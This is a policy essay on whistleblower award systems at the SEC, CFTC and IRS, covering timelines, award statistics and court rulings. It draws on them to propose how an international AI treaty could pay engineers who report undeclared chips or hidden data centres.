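### From tip to payment at the SEC

An SEC claim starts with a form on which the informant declares, under penalty of perjury, that her information is true as far as she knows. If she first gives the information another way, such as in an interview, she has 30 days to send the form. SEC staff may then spend years investigating the company and negotiating with it.

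If the case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and the whistleblower has 90 days to apply for an award. If she misses that deadline, she can lose the award however useful her information was, according to Mondaq's *How SEC Whistleblower Awards Work And Who Can Qualify*. The SEC's claims staff then send her a preliminary determination. If she contests it, the commissioners decide and issue a final order. She can appeal a refusal to a federal court, but not the award percentage if it is between 10% and 30%. The SEC pays her only after it has collected money from the violator.

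The SEC gave no average time for any of these stages in its report for fiscal year 2025, but court records show that one claim was still in dispute more than three years after the SEC refused it. *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rogers, 2026) describes the claim, which the SEC refused in March 2023. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the claimant's appeal in September 2025 and ordered the SEC in April 2026 to reconsider one part of the refusal. The claimant then asked the Supreme Court for more time to challenge the rest (Doe, 2026).

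Some CFTC claims have lasted much longer. In November 2014 the agency penalised five banks for manipulating benchmark exchange rates. The D.C. Circuit did not decide Stephen Jennions's claim for an award in those cases until July 2026, more than eleven years later (Wilkins, 2026).

Trevor Kitchen, a currency trader, also claimed an award for action against five banks over exchange rates. The penalties totalled $1.475 billion, and he sought $147 million (Berg, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs CFTC Denial Of $147M Whistleblower Award*). That is about 10%, the lowest award the law allows. The D.C. Circuit upheld the CFTC's refusal in June 2026 (Henderson, 2026). The court found that Kitchen had not given specific, credible and timely information about the conduct on which the cases were based (Orrick, 2026, *D.C. Circuit upholds CFTC denial of foreign exchange trader whistleblower award*).

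Tax awards are slow even when nobody disputes the claim. In the early 2020s the IRS took more than ten years on average to pay awards required by law. The IRS doesn't pay awards from money it may have to refund, and a taxpayer can contest a bill within the IRS and then in court, and usually has two years after paying to ask for a refund. Birkenfeld received his award sooner, about five years after he first met Justice Department lawyers, but UBS had settled early instead of contesting the case.

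If an AI agreement paid fixed sums, an engineer who reported a violation would not have to wait for anyone to collect a fine. She could still wait years if there were no deadline for deciding her claim.

### Four years of SEC awards

SEC awards fell by about 90% between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, then partly recovered. The table's figures come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The totals for money ordered are adjusted from 2024 on, so the 2026 total, for example, leaves out $235 million that violators had satisfied in other authorities' cases.

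| Fiscal year | Awards | Tips received | Stand-alone enforcement cases | Money ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $600 million | 18,000 | 501 | $4.9 billion |
| 2024 | $255 million | 24,000 | 431 | $3.6 billion |
| 2025 | About $60 million | 27,000 | 303 | $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | About $158 million | 26,000 | 235 | $860 million |

A few very large awards account for much of the change in annual totals. The record $279 million award made up nearly half of the 2023 total, and a single award of more than $50 million made up about a third of the 2026 total. The number of recipients changed less, from 47 in 2024 to 48 in 2025 and 65 in 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), a summary of the report the SEC published on 16 November 2026.

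The recovery may not last, because awards in one year mostly come from cases the SEC brought several years earlier. Even if informants had started every case in 2026 and the SEC collected all $860 million, awards at 30% would total only $258 million. An engineer's chance of an award can therefore fall because an agency brings fewer cases, even if the rules stay the same.

### A quarter without awards

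The SEC denied all 24 award claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. This was only the second time since 2016 that the programme had made no awards in the first quarter of a fiscal year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

One explanation is that the SEC had become stricter. *Evaluating The SEC's Rising Whistleblower Denial Rate* (Dubow, Reid and Parker, 2025) had already reported that the agency refused a record percentage of claims in 2025, and Smoak considers it "more stingy" than before. Smoak writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, but also finds that the SEC still strongly supports the programme.

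The other explanation is that the SEC had fewer good claims to decide. It complained in its 2025 report that frivolous claims delay the review of better ones. That year it issued 198 preliminary summary dispositions, under a shortened procedure for claims that are easy to refuse. Clearing out weak claims would produce many refusals even if standards hadn't changed. A government shutdown also closed much of the SEC for 43 days of the quarter, and staff may have finished the simplest refusals first.

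The number of refusals can't settle the question. If each claim had the same chance of success as in 2025, about 15%, and the decisions were independent, the chance of 24 refusals in a row would be about 2%. But the decisions probably weren't independent, because several people often claim for the same case.

The SEC resumed awards in March with about $570,000 for three people, and Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) lists awards of $7 million and $20 million among those that followed. The resumption fits a temporary shortage of good claims better than a lasting decision to stop paying, but it doesn't show whether the SEC applied stricter standards to the claims it refused.

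The CFTC's payments are just as uneven. It awarded more than $150 million to ten people between July and September 2026, according to Newsroom America, and more than $11 million to 14 people in November. Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026) puts the total since 2014 at more than $590 million. The July to September awards and the award of nearly $200 million in 2021 make up well over half of that.

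### Claimants who told someone else first

On 9 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the SEC's denial of a whistleblower award to a man who had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme. *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* (Corso, 2026) reports that the man gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way.

*D.C. Circuit Sets Harmful Precedent for Media-First Whistleblowers* (Jones, 2026) reports that the journalist helped bring the evidence to federal investigators, and that an SEC official urged the journalist to tell the man to file a complaint. Two of the three judges concluded that his own submission came too late to contribute to the case, even though his disclosure to the journalist started the investigation. Jones strongly opposes the ruling and is fighting her own court case over her dismissal.

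The claimant in the April case had also gone to the press, but he lost because his submission to the SEC did not count as voluntary. SEC staff opened an investigation after reading news stories based on what he had revealed, then contacted him. He sent the SEC's form more than eleven months later. The court upheld the rule that information must arrive before an authority asks for it. It said he could have spoken to journalists without losing an award if he had also told the SEC before it contacted him. Courthouse News reports that two other people received $12 million for the same investigation.

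He won on one point, the SEC's refusal to exempt him from its rules. The SEC had explained the refusal in a footnote that did little more than repeat the purpose of the law. The court ruled that this was not enough, because he had made a credible argument and the SEC had granted exemptions before.

People who report only to their employer can also be denied an award. In May 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial of an award to a woman who had complained inside her company, in *Jane Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026). She had not gone to the SEC within the 120 days allowed after an internal report, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit is considering claims by people whose reports the SEC found on its own before using anything they sent, according to National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance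 of NWC’s Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*.

The SEC has good reason to want information before the press gets it, since a news story warns the violator. A government that read about its hidden data hall in a newspaper could move the chips before inspectors arrived. But an engineer may trust a journalist more than a treaty body that shares its information with the United States and China, and denying awards to people who go to the press first would discourage her from coming forward at all.

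American tax law is a better model. It does not require information to be given voluntarily, and it allows a full award to the original source even if the case began with a news story. An AI agreement could do the same, but reduce the engineer's award if the story gave the violator time to hide evidence. She could prove she was the source by sending the treaty body a sealed copy of her evidence before the story appeared.

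### Screening thousands of reports

Two people sent nearly half of the tips the SEC received in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. One employee spending 20 minutes on each of their tips would need about six years to read them.

Tips from everyone else rose by more than a third in fiscal year 2025, to about 15,000. Jarvis (2026) reports in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that lawyers attribute a recent surge in tips to artificial intelligence and expect some of them to lead to good cases. Software can help an honest employee organise her evidence, but it can also produce hundreds of plausible accusations in an afternoon.

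The SEC bans people who repeatedly file frivolous award applications, but they can still send tips. The threat of a perjury charge is more useful because it applies from the first form a person files. Even an anonymous informant must sign a declaration, which her lawyer keeps.

A treaty body would struggle to use either penalty. No international court tries people for lying to inspectors, and if the treaty left perjury to national courts, an accused government could charge the engineer with it. The treaty should therefore allow prosecution only outside the accused country, and only after an independent body has found that she lied. For other false reports, the treaty body could refuse payment and give the sender's later reports a lower priority, but it should still read them because they may be correct.

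A government hiding a data centre could flood the reporting channel with false reports. Suppose it sends 5,000 invented reports about 300 sites. If staff read the reports in turn, a genuine report from an engineer may wait for months. If software first groups the reports by location, staff can check each site against satellite images and electricity records, and start with any report containing details that an outsider couldn't know, such as the serial numbers on a chip delivery. The government could respond by inventing more sites, but each one would need a real building with a large power supply to pass the check.

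### Who should decide when a state is accused?

The draft AI treaty's Executive Council is a poor body to decide on awards, because the United States or China could block an award to someone who had reported that country. If the treaty barred the accused country from voting, the other would decide alone.

A vote works better when many countries take part. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI agreement with enough members could copy this rule for its own inspections. But no country has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether the rule would work in a serious dispute.

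Even a large council would judge award claims badly, because governments vote with their allies. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an investigation that had blamed the Syrian government, its ally, for a chemical attack. If awards depended on such votes, an engineer would have to guess how much diplomatic support her government had before reporting a violation.

An independent panel would be safer than a body in which governments hold vetoes, because a government with a veto could always block a claim. The parties could appoint 15 judges and technical experts for single seven-year terms and draw three of them by lot for each claim, leaving out citizens of the accused country. If a government secretly controlled three of the 15, none of them its citizen, the chance that they would hold at least two of the three seats on a given panel would be about 8%.

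Arbitration gives each side more influence over who decides, since each side typically picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third. That would be reasonable between the engineer and the treaty body, but if the accused state were a side, it would appoint one of the people who read her evidence and could use the proceedings to identify her. Arbitration between states also tends to take years. It would suit a later dispute over whether the violator must reimburse the other parties for an award, since the engineer would already have been paid.

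The panel should decide only the questions that determine whether an informant is paid, such as whether the site she reported contained undeclared chips and whether her report helped inspectors find them. The council should decide whether the state broke the treaty and how to respond. The United States and China could then argue for years about sanctions without delaying the award. States might also accept an independent panel more readily if it had no power to punish them.

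### Deadlines and payment

An engineer's report of a violation should also count as her application for an award, unless she declines it. A 90-day deadline for applying that starts with a public notice suits an investor in New York, but an engineer in a closed country might not see the notice, or might endanger herself by answering it. She would still need to prove her identity before collecting the award, but could do that years later.

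Suppose the treaty pays $500,000 of the cooling engineer's $5 million award early. The council would have three days to vote on the inspection, and the panel would have 30 days from the inspection request to approve the first payment. After inspectors confirmed that the chips were there, the panel would have another 90 days to decide on the remaining $4.5 million. Separate staff should handle the claim so that paperwork doesn't delay the inspection.

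Officials may ignore a deadline if nothing happens when they miss it. The treaty could therefore guarantee a minimum award, such as $1 million including any earlier payment, that falls due automatically on the 91st day after inspectors confirm undeclared chips. The panel could continue to consider the rest of the award. This rule might occasionally pay someone whose report contributed nothing, but it would not reward an invented violation, since inspectors would already have found the chips.

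### Secret evidence and appeals

An intelligence service could deprive the engineer of her award by claiming, on secret evidence, that it already knew about the hall. To prevent this, the parties could adapt Szilard's sealed envelopes. Whenever a party learned of a suspected site, it would give the panel a digital fingerprint of its intelligence report. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents, but the panel could later use it to check that the report existed on that date and that nobody had changed it. A party could claim prior knowledge only if it had lodged a fingerprint before the engineer came forward. To stop parties from lodging vague suspicions about every large building, the panel should count only reports that give the location and specific evidence of undeclared chips.

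The panel would still have to read the original report. A lawyer with security clearance could read it too and argue for the engineer without telling her what it contained. British courts use such lawyers, called special advocates, in some national security cases. They can't ask the client to explain or rebut what they have read, so the arrangement would protect the engineer much less than an ordinary hearing, but it is better than leaving her unrepresented.

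When the panel denies a claim, it should have to name the condition the claimant failed to meet and explain why it treated her differently from earlier claimants. The SEC's footnote in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) shows why a general statement of policy isn't enough. If a full explanation would expose a source, the panel could give the claimant a summary and keep the complete version for an appeal. American courts already separate public and secret versions of their opinions. The D.C. Circuit filed its opinion in *John Doe* under seal on 17 April and reissued it two weeks later.

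The engineer should be able to appeal without giving up her anonymity. In *Petition for Review* (2026), Fixler challenged an SEC order in her own name. The SEC took the position that a claimant who does so gives up confidentiality unless she promptly seeks a court order. A treaty could let the engineer appeal using the code she received when she reported.

Three other panel members could decide the appeal within 60 days. The accused state should have no right to appeal an award, because it could use an appeal to delay payment and learn more about the informant. The state could instead dispute the inspectors' findings before the council.

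### Several people report the same hall

At the SEC, all the claimants in a case share a single award, which the agency divides mainly by how significant each person's information was and when it arrived. The CFTC's November award went to 14 people, who received about $800,000 each on average. The CFTC did not say how it divided the money.

Sharing a fixed sum could stop people from reporting. If six people split $5 million equally, each gets about $833,000, less than the $1 million that reporting would cost the cooling engineer. She and her colleagues might all keep quiet because each expects the others to report.

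The treaty could instead guarantee the full $5 million to the first person whose report was good enough to justify an inspection, and set aside up to $2 million more for people who confirmed it independently. That would make a second report worthwhile without reducing the first informant's award. It would also give the treaty body the second account it might need if the government refused to let inspectors in.

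Paying only the first reporter in full would encourage people to report quickly, which is useful because a prohibited training run can end within days. It would also be unfair if two engineers reported the same hall an hour apart. The panel could treat reports that arrive within the same 48 hours as joint and divide the combined $7 million among the reporters.

An engineer might give her notes to a friend so that he could claim the extra money. The panel should therefore pay a second informant only for correct details that the first report did not contain. A friend with copied notes would have nothing to add, whereas an electrician who had worked in the same hall could describe the transformers.
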